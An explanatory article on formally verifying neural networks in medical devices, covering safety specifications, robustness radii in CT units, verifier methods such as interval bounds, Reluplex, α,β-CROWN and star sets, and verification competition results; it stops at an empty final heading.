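# Formal verification and visual explanation for checking the safety, fairness and robustness of medical AI models

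## What has to be confirmed about a medical model, and how a requirement becomes a formula

Medical AI models are computer programs that turn patient data into something a clinician or a device acts on, such as a label on a scan, a risk score or a dose. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers, adjusting them until the outputs match a large collection of past cases. Nobody can read these numbers the way an engineer reads ordinary code, so someone has to check afterwards whether the model is safe, whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, and whether it still works when a scanner is a little noisy.

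The most familiar check is to test the model on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Formal verification means proving by computation that a model obeys a stated rule for every input in a defined set, or finding an input that breaks the rule. Engineers have long applied it to hardware, security protocols and distributed software, and researchers have more recently adapted it to neural networks (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, *When to Trust AI*, 2023). Visual explanation produces a picture, usually a heatmap laid over the patient's image, that colours the parts of the input by their estimated influence on the output. A person then judges whether that influence makes medical sense.

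A proof requires a mathematical object and a mathematical rule for it to satisfy. A trained network is already a mathematical object. The rule is harder to obtain, and none exists for some of the things clinicians care about most.

### A trained network is a fixed function

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of neurons and returns another list. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers.

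Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), both neurons of the first layer come to 1, z₃ comes to 4 and z₄ to 1, so the outputs are 4 and −9. If the network is a classifier, a last step called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the largest number. Here that is the first class, with a value above 0.9999. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call this largest value the network's confidence. Confidence is an output like any other, and the calculation does not guarantee that it equals the true probability of disease.

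Two medical devices will serve as examples, both from *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators work out common terms. The first is software that predicts whether and where a radiology image shows evidence of cancer. If the image is a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels, the function has 262,144 inputs, one brightness value per pixel. The second is an automated insulin delivery system. Its model predicts the user's blood glucose from sensor readings and facts about behaviour, such as carbohydrates eaten and exercise planned, and another part of the software then calculates how much insulin to give. The model's function has few inputs, each meaningful to a doctor.

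A proof about f holds only for the version of f that was analysed. This suits what the glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a "locked" model, which returns the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. Retraining produces a different function, so the proof no longer applies. But Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025) that a resource-intensive verification does not need to be repeated until the model changes.

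### What a test, a proof and a picture each establish

There are far too many possible images to test them all. If each pixel of a 512 by 512 slice takes one of 256 grey levels, the number of different slices is 256 to the power 262,144, which has more than 630,000 digits. Testing therefore relies on a sample and statistics. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients drawn at random from the people it will serve, its error rate among those people is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This result is strong and useful, but it describes an average over a population. It doesn't identify which patients the model will get wrong, and it no longer applies if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Dolcetti and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy, precision and recall measure performance without guaranteeing it.

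Unlike statistical testing, a proof covers every input in its set, including rare ones, without assuming how often each will occur. But it proves only the rule someone wrote down, for the set of inputs someone chose. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard on formal methods for this purpose, treats the two approaches as complementary: statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

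A heatmap can help people notice something that nobody thought to specify, such as a chest X-ray model relying on the hospital's marker in the corner of the image. But it comes with no sample size and no rule for deciding whether the model passes, and two radiologists can disagree about the same heatmap.

### Verification is not validation

Regulators distinguish verification from validation. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), adapting the quality standard ISO 9000, defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements. The evidence may come from an inspection, a review of documents or an alternative calculation, so a computed proof fits the definition. Validation concerns the product's intended use in practice. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, follows the US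 device regulation of the time in defining it as objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements of a specific intended use.

(That regulation has since changed. Its successor, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), borrows its definitions from ISO 13485 and ISO 9000, and FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page gives 2 February 2026 as the date it took effect. FDA regards the old and new requirements as substantially similar.)

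The difference between verification and validation matters when a specification is wrong. If an insulin controller has a specified limit of 10 units an hour, a proof that it never exceeds 10 fully verifies it against that limit. But if small children will use the device and 10 units an hour is dangerous for them, it fails validation even though the proof is correct.

Machine learning developers often use "validation" in a third, confusing sense, to mean comparing candidate models and tuning their settings. FDA asks manufacturers to avoid that usage in a marketing submission, the file they send to the agency to be allowed to sell a device, and it reserves "test data" for data used in verification and validation. A reader who finds "validation accuracy 97%" in a research paper should therefore ask which data produced the figure. If those data helped to choose the model, the figure overstates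 its accuracy.

IMDRF recommends checking the model first and then the whole device. The model is evaluated on separate data and put through robustness checks such as stress testing, sensitivity analysis and deliberate attempts to break it. A theorem about a network belongs to this level. Clinical evaluation then takes in the user and the workflow too. For the cancer detector, it may concentrate on whether the output is accurate and clinically useful, while for the insulin system it may have to determine whether patients' outcomes improved.

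### Writing the safety property, and what a verifier can answer

A specification is the rule to be proved, written as a formula over the model's inputs and outputs. It has a precondition, which picks out a set X of inputs, and a postcondition, which picks out a set Y of permitted outputs. The safety property is then

for all x in X: f(x) is in Y.

Suppose a clinical team wants no insulin delivered while glucose is below 70 mg/dL. X contains every combination of inputs with glucose under 70 and all other inputs within the range the sensors can report. Y contains only a dose of zero. The function f has to cover the whole chain from sensor reading to dose, because a proof about the glucose predictor alone would leave out the step that sets the dose.

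The small network above can illustrate such a proof. If y₁ is a dose and both inputs range from −1 to 1, we can prove that the dose never exceeds 7. Since z₁ and z₂ are never negative, y₁ equals z₁ + 3z₂, or (z₁ + z₂) + 2z₂. When z₁ and z₂ are both positive, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, it is at most 2. So z₁ + z₂ is at most 2, 2z₂ is at most 4, and y₁ never exceeds 6. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. If the limit were 5, the property would fail, and the input (1, −1), which gives a dose of 6, would be a counterexample.

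A simpler method bounds each neuron separately. It gives an upper bound of 2 for both z₁ and z₂, so y₁ is at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. This bound is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the dose stays below 7, because the method doesn't account for the fact that z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2. A tool that uses this method and reports only what it can prove has to answer "unknown".

That tool is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved, but it is not complete, because a complete verifier always reaches a yes or a no if given enough time. The ISO/IEC standard accordingly allows for three results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, complete methods turn the network and the rule into a system of constraints and search it exhaustively, which is precise but scales badly. They describe incomplete methods as using approximations, which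 lets them handle larger networks but sometimes raises false alarms about properties that are true.

For a medical device, soundness matters more than completeness, because an unsound verifier can report that a dangerous device is safe. An incomplete verifier costs money, because engineers must buy more computing time or investigate alarms that may be false.

### Robustness around one image

The other standard formula concerns small changes to an input. Scan the same patient twice and the two images will differ. The ISO/IEC standard gives this very example, and puts the differences down to a slight turn of the body, a change in the lighting, a reflected object or noise from image processing. None of that should change the diagnosis. Local robustness puts the demand into symbols. In the version of Athavale and colleagues, a network is robust at an input x if

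for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The perturbation radius ε (epsilon) is the largest change that the claim covers. The double bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in several ways. A common measure for images is the largest change in any single pixel, so each pixel's value may rise or fall by up to ε, independently of the others. Even a tiny ε allows an enormous number of images. If each pixel of the CT slice can keep its value or change by one grey level in either direction, the claim must cover 3 to the power 262,144 images.

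Kwiatkowska and Zhang put y, the correct label of the image, on the right-hand side of the formula, where Athavale and colleagues put the network's own answer. The difference matters in a clinic because a network that mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, and keeps doing so under every small disturbance, is robust by Athavale and colleagues' formula but not by Kwiatkowska and Zhang's. Anyone reading a certificate (a guarantee for one trained model and one set of inputs) should check which formula it uses. The same goes for certified robustness, the share of test cases for which the model's answer is guaranteed not to change within the radius.

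Researchers can also ask how far an image can change before the model's answer flips, a distance that Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. Computing it exactly is intractable, so researchers bound it from both sides. A proof that the answer stays the same within radius ε makes ε a lower bound, and a counterexample at some larger distance makes that distance an upper bound.

### Why a guarantee for every image is hard to state

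A local guarantee covers one image and its surroundings, so it does not extend to the next patient. Plain global robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer for every pair of inputs x and x′ that lie within ε of each other. Athavale and colleagues explain that this is too strict, because only networks that give the same answer to every input can satisfy it. Any useful classifier labels some images "tumour" and others "no tumour". If we move from an image of one kind to an image of the other in steps smaller than ε, the answer must change at some step, and the images on either side of that step violate the requirement.

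Their repair is to demand stability only where the network is sure of itself:

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ: class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Here conf is the confidence and κ (kappa) a threshold. Changes of class are allowed, provided that the network's confidence sinks as it approaches the boundary. To check the rule they ran two copies of the network side by side, replaced softmax with a simpler function that bounds it, and built the result into an existing verifier called Marabou. Repeating the check at different thresholds also let them search for the lowest κ at which a network passes. They tried it on four networks trained on public datasets. (The paired form serves for fairness as well, with two inputs that differ in a patient's sex or age.)

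This version is attractive to a hospital because it could send every case with confidence below κ to a radiologist. But the guarantee doesn't cover those cases, and if κ turns out to be 0.99, there may be many of them.

Global properties are much easier to specify when each input has a meaning of its own. The ISO/IEC standard uses the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can list the valid speeds and distances and require a property to hold for all of them. The same can be done for an insulin controller. Published guarantees for image models are mostly local because no single pixel has its own valid medical range.

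The standard itself, numbered ISO/IEC 24029-2 and published in August 2023, is a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness. It applies to neural networks in any field. It starts from the domain, the set of inputs on which the network is meant to operate, and requires clearly defined attributes to describe it. Then it sets out four kinds of property:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies. Local robustness is a case of it.
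- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input does.
- Relevance is the order of importance of the inputs for the output, which is close to what a heatmap tries to display.
- Reachability is whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment, for instance whether a dosing system can bring a patient to a dangerous glucose level.

The remaining clauses match these properties to types of network and to proof methods, and follow robustness from design through to monitoring in use.

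### How large should epsilon be?

A robustness formula does not specify how large ε should be, and a certificate with a badly chosen ε can be correct but useless. In CT, for example, pixel values are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Software usually maps a window of this scale to the range 0 to 1, so ε has a physical meaning only if the window is known. A common radius in image recognition research is 1/255, which is one grey level in an ordinary digital picture. With a window 400 HU wide, this radius equals 400/255, or about 1.6 HU. It equals 0.3 HU with a window of 80 HU and nearly 8 HU with a window of 2,000 HU.

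The radius of 1.6 HU is less than half of one standard deviation of the noise on the least noisy of five head-CT scanners at one hospital centre. Barca and colleagues, in *A comprehensive assessment of physical image quality of five different scanners*, measured these scanners with a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient, and found standard deviations from 3.5 to 5.7 HU. *Quantitation of clinical feedback on image quality differences between two CT scanner models* reports similar values for ten scanners, 4.5 to 5.6 HU on average in water.

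Differences between machines are larger still. In *Evaluating the use of diagnostic CT with flattening filter free beams*, the same water insert measured 0, −10 and −5 HU on three scanners at the same tube voltage. On a single photon-counting scanner, polystyrene measured between −51.8 and −14.8 HU depending on the protocol, according to *Assessment of Image Quality Performance of a Photon-Counting Computed Tomography Scanner*. *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols* cites a tolerance of ±7 HU from the American College of Radiology, which sets no single limit for noise because noise depends on the protocol and the clinical question.

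| Change | Size in HU | In steps of 1/255 (window of 400 HU) |
|---|---|---|
| The radius 1/255 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pixel noise, one standard deviation (Barca and colleagues) | 3.5 to 5.7 | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Permitted calibration error | 7 | 4.5 |
| Water on three scanners | 10 | 6.4 |
| Polystyrene under different protocols | 37 | 24 |

To cover ordinary noise, ε would have to be roughly ten to seventeen times the customary 1/255. The formula requires every pixel to stay within the radius, and the noisiest of a slice's 262,144 pixels deviates by much more than one standard deviation. If the noise were normally distributed and independent from pixel to pixel, the largest deviation in a slice would typically be about 4.6 standard deviations, or 16 to 26 HU on Barca and colleagues' scanners. This figure is rough because real CT noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels.

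A change that large can affect a diagnosis. Doctors use thresholds of 10 to 16 HU to recognise adrenal adenomas, benign tumours of the adrenal gland, and an increase of 10 HU matters in judging kidney cysts. *Validation of a novel 3D-printed anthropomorphic pediatric abdomen phantom using photon-counting CT* reports both figures. The paper cites no established limit within which two CT values count as equivalent, because the search for one found none, so it uses ±6 HU, just under the smallest figure it collected for diagnostic thresholds and differences between scanners. In the 400 HU window, 6 HU is 0.015, or nearly 4/255. A robustness claim with an ε of 20 HU would require a classifier to give the same answer on both sides of a threshold that doctors use to tell one lesion from another, so for some tasks the specification itself would be wrong.

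A sensible choice therefore starts from a named disturbance, measured in physical units, converted with the window the model uses, and compared with the smallest change that ought to alter the diagnosis. If the disturbance is larger than that change, as with noise here, the problem is the shape of the set. Noise does not push every pixel in the worst possible direction at once, and a calibration error shifts the value of water by about the same amount everywhere in the image. A set with a single unknown, the size of the shift, describes calibration much better than a set with 262,144 unknowns. The standard's own example of a local property, all rotations of an image within 5 degrees, also has only one unknown.

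### Why "detects every tumour" has no formula

The requirement that patients would put first is also the hardest to write down. It ought to look like this:

for all x: if x shows a tumour, then class(f(x)) = "tumour".

The second half is fine, but the first half needs a definition of "shows a tumour" in terms of 262,144 brightness values, and nobody has one. Such a definition would itself be a perfect tumour detector, so there would be no reason to train a network. In practice the truth comes from outside the image, typically from a source such as a biopsy. FDA's glossary calls this source a reference standard, the best available method for establishing the true state of the patient, and the model's developers receive its result as a label attached to the data. The pixels may not even contain a correct answer, since a tumour too faint to register can leave an image that a healthy patient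 could also have produced.

One way round this is to use labelled images as anchors. Given 1,000 scans with confirmed tumours, a verifier could use Kwiatkowska and Zhang's version of the formula to prove that the network outputs "tumour" throughout a small neighbourhood of each scan. But the scan of patient 1,001 shows a different body, so it will differ from all the others by far more than a few Hounsfield units and fall outside every neighbourhood. The proof therefore doesn't cover that scan, and testing is needed to assess whether the network will detect the tumour.

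Another approach is to use a second network to supply the missing definition. Dolcetti and colleagues mention work in which researchers trained a generative model to turn the states of a system into plausible images, then obtained guarantees over the images it can produce. The same could be done for tumours of a given size and position. The proof would then be only as good as the generator's images of tumours, and no one can prove that those images are accurate.

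The properties that can still be proved for an image classifier are mostly forms of stability, which is easy to achieve on its own. A program that answers "no tumour" to every image satisfies Athavale and colleagues' definition of local robustness at any radius, and their global definition too. The ISO/IEC standard's pairing of stability with sensitivity reflects this problem, since a good network must ignore noise but respond to changes that carry information. Telling the two apart in pixels, however, again requires someone to specify what a tumour looks like.

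Dosing controllers have less of this problem because glucose, time and insulin have units and agreed danger levels, so "no insulin below 70 mg/dL" is both a medical statement and a formula. Even then, a proof about the network alone can only show that its output stays within a limit. Whether a dose within that limit is right depends on how the patient's body responds, and a formula about that needs a mathematical model of the patient as well as the model of the controller.

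## Proving a property of a trained network

A dosing network with one input and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand, and the methods that verify much larger networks all work on it too. The network is

d(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1),

where x runs from 0 to 2 and d is the dose. The requirement is that the dose never exceeds 1.5. Up to x = 1 the neuron ReLU(x − 1) outputs zero, so the dose equals x. Beyond x = 1 the dose equals x − 2(x − 1), which is 2 − x. It therefore climbs from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and never comes near 1.5. A verifier has to reach that conclusion without a graph, because nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs.

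### Intervals, lines and splits

The method that needs the least computation is interval propagation, the neuron-by-neuron calculation that gave the loose bound of 8 in the earlier example. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1. These ranges give an upper bound on the dose of 2 − 2 × 0 = 2 and a lower bound of 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. The range from −2 to 2 is correct but too wide to prove whether the dose stays within a limit of 1.5. It is too wide because a dose of 2 would require x to be 2 for one neuron and at most 1 for the other.

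Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping x in the formula. Since x is never negative, ReLU(x) is simply x, and researchers call such a neuron stable. The neuron ReLU(x − 1) is unstable, because x − 1 can have either sign and the graph has a kink at x = 1. The verifier replaces the kinked graph with a straight line below it and another above it. Any line s(x − 1) with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph, which gives

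d(x) ≤ x − 2s(x − 1).

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum lies at one end of the range.

| Slope s | Bound at x = 0 | Bound at x = 2 | Upper limit on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A slope of 0.5, or any other slope from 0.25 to 0.75, proves the property, while slopes of 0 and 1 do no better than intervals. Bounding the lowest dose requires a line above the kink, and x/2 is the tightest one. It gives d(x) ≥ x − 2(x/2) = 0, so the linear bounds recover the true range exactly. In a deep network, linear bounds are usually not exact, because each layer adds error to the errors of the layers before it.

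The verifier can also split the problem at x = 1. The dose is x on the left and 2 − x on the right, so it never exceeds 1 in either half. With one more split, at x = 1.5, interval propagation also becomes enough to prove the property. Its upper bounds on the dose are 1 for x between 0 and 1, 1.5 for x between 1 and 1.5, and 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 for x between 1.5 and 2.

### Searching for a violation with a solver

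A solver searches for an input that breaks the rule instead of bounding the dose. It expresses the network and the violation of the rule as constraints, then looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. If none exist, the rule holds. Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the best-known early tool of this kind, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities.

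The variable r is the output of the neuron ReLU(x − 1). The constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, d = x − 2r, d > 1.5 and r = ReLU(x − 1). All are linear except the last, so Reluplex starts with only r ≥ 0 in its place.

1. The simplex method finds x = 2, r = 0 and d = 2. But ReLU(2 − 1) is 1, so r has the wrong value.
2. Reluplex repairs r by setting it to 1. The dose drops to 0, which no longer exceeds 1.5.
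3. Repairs like this can go round in circles, so after several failures Reluplex splits the problem. If the neuron is off, x is at most 1 and the dose is x. If it is on, x is at least 1 and the dose is 2 − x. Neither case allows a dose above 1.5, which completes the proof.

Athavale and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, for their global property. Marabou tightens the bounds on neurons before and during the search, so fewer neurons need splitting. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, records every combination of neuron states that has led to a contradiction and skips later cases that contain it.

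### Linear bounds with branch and bound

α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier of recent years, starts from the linear bounds above. It came first in the annual competition of neural network verifiers in both 2025 and 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

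The α stands for the slopes. On the dosing network, the upper limit is 2 − 2s for any slope s up to 0.5, so each small increase in s lowers the limit until it reaches 1. In a large network, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons together in this way, on a graphics processor (GPU). If the limit is still too high, α,β-CROWN picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It then bounds both cases, discards any it can prove and splits the rest, a method called branch and bound.

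The β stands for multipliers that bring each split into the bound. Take the case x ≥ 1, where the dose is 2 − x. If the verifier maximises 2 − x over the original range, it gets 2 at x = 0, a point outside the case. It can instead add b(x − 1), where b is zero or positive. This term is never negative when x ≥ 1, so the sum is still an upper limit on the dose:

d(x) ≤ 2 − x + b(x − 1).

With b = 1, the right-hand side equals 1 everywhere. The verifier has used the split without calling a separate solver, so it can process many cases at once on a GPU.

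The 2026 competition shows roughly how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, optimises the slopes but never splits, and it produced 544 proofs where α,β-CROWN produced 1,982. (Some of the difference comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.)

### Star sets

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, pushes a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and looks at the set that comes out. It describes each set as a star. In the definition that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, give, a star has a centre c, directions v₁ to vₘ and linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction:

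{ c + t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ, where P t ≤ q }.

The inputs of the dosing network form a star with centre 1 and one direction of length 1, so x = 1 + t with t between −1 and 1. Multiplying a star by weights and adding biases gives another star, with no loss of precision. Applying a ReLU may not give a single star, so NNV's exact method splits the star in two wherever a neuron is unstable. The dose is 1 + t for negative t and 1 − t for positive t, and it ranges from 0 to 1 in both pieces.

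The approximate method keeps one star and adds a variable r for the neuron's output, with the constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ t and r ≤ (t + 1)/2. The dose is then 1 + t − 2r, which is at most 1. These constraints include both lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, so there is no need to choose between them, but finding the maximum now requires solving a linear program.

Exact stars can also give the complete set of inputs that break a rule, which is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample. If the dose limit were 0.8, the two pieces would show that the network breaks it for every x between 0.8 and 1.2 and for no other x.

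### Why exact verification can take so long

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm can always find one, or show that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof translates 3-SAT puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, every variable is true or false, each clause lists three conditions, and a solution makes at least one condition in every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "A, or not B, or C" becomes the neuron ReLU(b − a − c), which outputs 1 when the clause fails (A false, B true, C false) and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron per clause and subtracts their outputs from 1, so the result is 1 only if every clause holds. Because the network also accepts fractions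 such as 0.5, a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for every variable. This expression is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the second output shows whether any input is a fraction. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

In practice, run time depends much more on the number of unstable neurons, those that can be either on or off across the inputs being checked, than on the number of parameters. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check, but n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Fifty allow up to about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years to check at a million a second. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network into one that computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

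NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. The competition includes 100 problems translated from 3-SAT, with up to 100 variables, and four of the 2026 tools solved them all. The oldest benchmark in regular use consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Kaulen and colleagues report that verification originally took from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 round, three tools solved all 186 problems, and α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in only about two seconds.

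### What "unknown" and "timeout" mean to a reviewer

A verifier reports "unknown" when it has finished its calculation but the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. Running the same method again will not help, but a tighter method or more splitting might. A timeout means the verifier reached its time limit before finishing the search. The search could need only a little more time or an impractical amount, and the reviewer cannot tell which from the output.

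Tumlin and colleagues ran both star methods on 20 collision-avoidance problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The exact method produced 8 proofs, 3 violations and 9 timeouts. The approximate method produced 10 proofs, 3 violations and 7 unknowns. A timeout or an unknown is not evidence that the network is safe or that it is dangerous. The approximate method settled more problems and took an average of 0.7 seconds, compared with 58 for the exact method, but only the exact method is complete.

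A reviewer should ask for all four counts, the time limit and the hardware, because "no violations found" can describe a network with 1,000 proofs or 1,000 timeouts. If the verifier neither proved nor disproved a property that matters for safety, the manufacturer still has to deal with it by running a stronger tool, adding a simple check that caps the output, or restricting the inputs on which the device may operate.

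### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers can also make the network easier to verify by using certified training. The algorithm takes a small box of inputs around each training image, computes the range of possible outputs for that box, often by interval propagation, and adjusts the weights until even the worst output in the range gives the right class.

This can make a network less accurate, as the dosing network illustrates. Interval propagation gives an upper limit of 2 on its dose. If we multiply both output weights by 0.75, the limit drops to 1.5, and interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, proves the property. But the dose at x = 1 also falls from 1 to 0.75. If 1 was the right dose, the patient gets a quarter too little, although the original network was already safe.

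Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained in this way. Each was tested on 10,000 images using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for four of them are below. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Data and radius ε | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Timeouts |
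|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training produces networks with over 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training at a radius of 8/255 reduces that accuracy by more than a third and certifies only about one image in three. Covering ordinary CT noise would require a larger radius, between 10/255 and 17/255. Few hospitals would accept a detector that misses many more tumours in exchange for a guarantee that its answers are stable.

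Timeouts also make it hard to compare the two networks for 2/255. If the answers were stable and correct for every image that timed out, the certified share would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the other. It is therefore still unknown which network is more robust, even after 1,000 seconds per image.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

FANNet, published by Mahum Naseer and colleagues in 2020, was one of the earliest medical applications. It used model checking, an older technique for exploring every state of a system, to analyse a small fully connected network that classified leukaemia. The network tolerated noise of up to 11% in its inputs, and the analysis identified the inputs to which it was most sensitive.

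Verifiers now handle networks thousands of times larger. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems in the competition's main track, or 95.4%. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 93.8%, as well as all 245 in the extended track. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The participating teams vote on which benchmarks go in the main track, and in 2026 they added several hard ones, so the small drop does not mean that the tool got worse.

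| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filter | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Convolutional, residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | Convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
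| Vision transformers | Attention | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN's overall share of 93.8% is raised by the tiny sentence filters, which make up almost a third of the problems. Without them its share is 90.9%. In other respects the benchmarks are harder than everyday problems. Their designers removed the photographs that a basic method could already certify, and the tools had only 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or transformer problem, whereas a manufacturer can let a verifier run for a week. The overall share is therefore useful for comparing progress between tools, but it does not reliably predict how well a verifier would do on a particular medical model.

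VGG-16 is another example of why size alone is a poor guide to whether a network's properties can be proved. It has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, more than half the number of pixels in a CT slice, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Some of these allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable.

No benchmark in the competition contains a medical scan, and the sentence filters are the closest it comes to medicine. One of the two filters was trained on questions that people asked medical chatbots and is meant to help prevent harmful advice. Each problem is to determine whether the filter classifies every point correctly in a box that encloses rewordings of one sentence, where each sentence is represented by a list of 30 numbers. For 662 of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN found a point that the filter misclassifies. This is a poor result for the filters, but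 it may overstate their weakness, because a point inside the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

Year-to-year progress has been uneven. α,β-CROWN improved from 64.5% to 80% on CIFAR-100 but slipped from 62.5% to 61.5% on vision transformers. A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in 2026. That result deserves some suspicion because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

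Many recent medical models use attention, the mechanism in transformers that weights the other parts of an image or text when processing each part. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds fit such products loosely. The competition's transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the standard base-size vision transformer has twelve layers and about 86 million parameters.

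### NNV3 against a commercial library

Many medical device engineers already work in MATLAB, and most will not start with a competition-winning verifier that needs expert tuning. Tumlin and colleagues compared two tools available for MATLAB, NNV and a commercial alternative, MathWorks' AI Verification Library.

| Problems | MathWorks library: proved / violated / open | NNV3, approximate stars: proved / violated / open |
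|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, property 3 (20) | 0 / 3 / 17 | 10 / 3 / 7 |
| Collision avoidance, property 4 (20) | 0 / 1 / 19 | 9 / 3 / 8 |
| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning (50) | 20 / 11 / 19 | 32 / 14 / 4 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (62) | 10 / 47 / 5 | 10 / 47 / 5 |
| Small image classifiers (30) | 0 / 9 / 21 | 0 / 10 / 20 |

The library's zeros, like the useless range of −2 to 2 for the dosing network, come from interval bounds. The version that Tumlin and colleagues tested offers no other method for limits on an output. It has a more precise method for checking the robustness of a classification, and on that task both tools certified all 25 handwritten digits at every radius up to 8/255. The library took about 10 seconds at each radius, while NNV3's time rose from 6 seconds to 35. NNV3's own developers made the comparison, but the pattern is the one to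 expect from the mathematics. A developer who tries only the built-in interval method on a dosing limit may wrongly conclude that verification doesn't work.

NNV3 supports an unusually wide range of networks, including those for video, three-dimensional images and graphs. It does not support attention, and Tumlin and colleagues list transformers as work in progress. For networks too large for exact analysis, it also has a sampling-based mode whose guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

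### When rounding makes a verdict wrong

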